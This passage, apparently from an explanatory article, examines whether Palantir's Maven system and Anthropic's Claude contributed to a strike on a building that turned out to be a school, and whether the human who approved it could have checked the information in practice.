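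Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). That may be true even if the system contributed to the error, since software can correctly process a record that is wrong. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. But even if a human had formal authority over the strike, that person may not have had any practical way to discover that the building was a school.

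The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so public accounts still rely on unnamed officials and on companies with a stake in the findings. Until investigators establish who saw which information and how long they had to consider it, it is too early to say whether the person who approved the strike skipped a check or had no means of checking.
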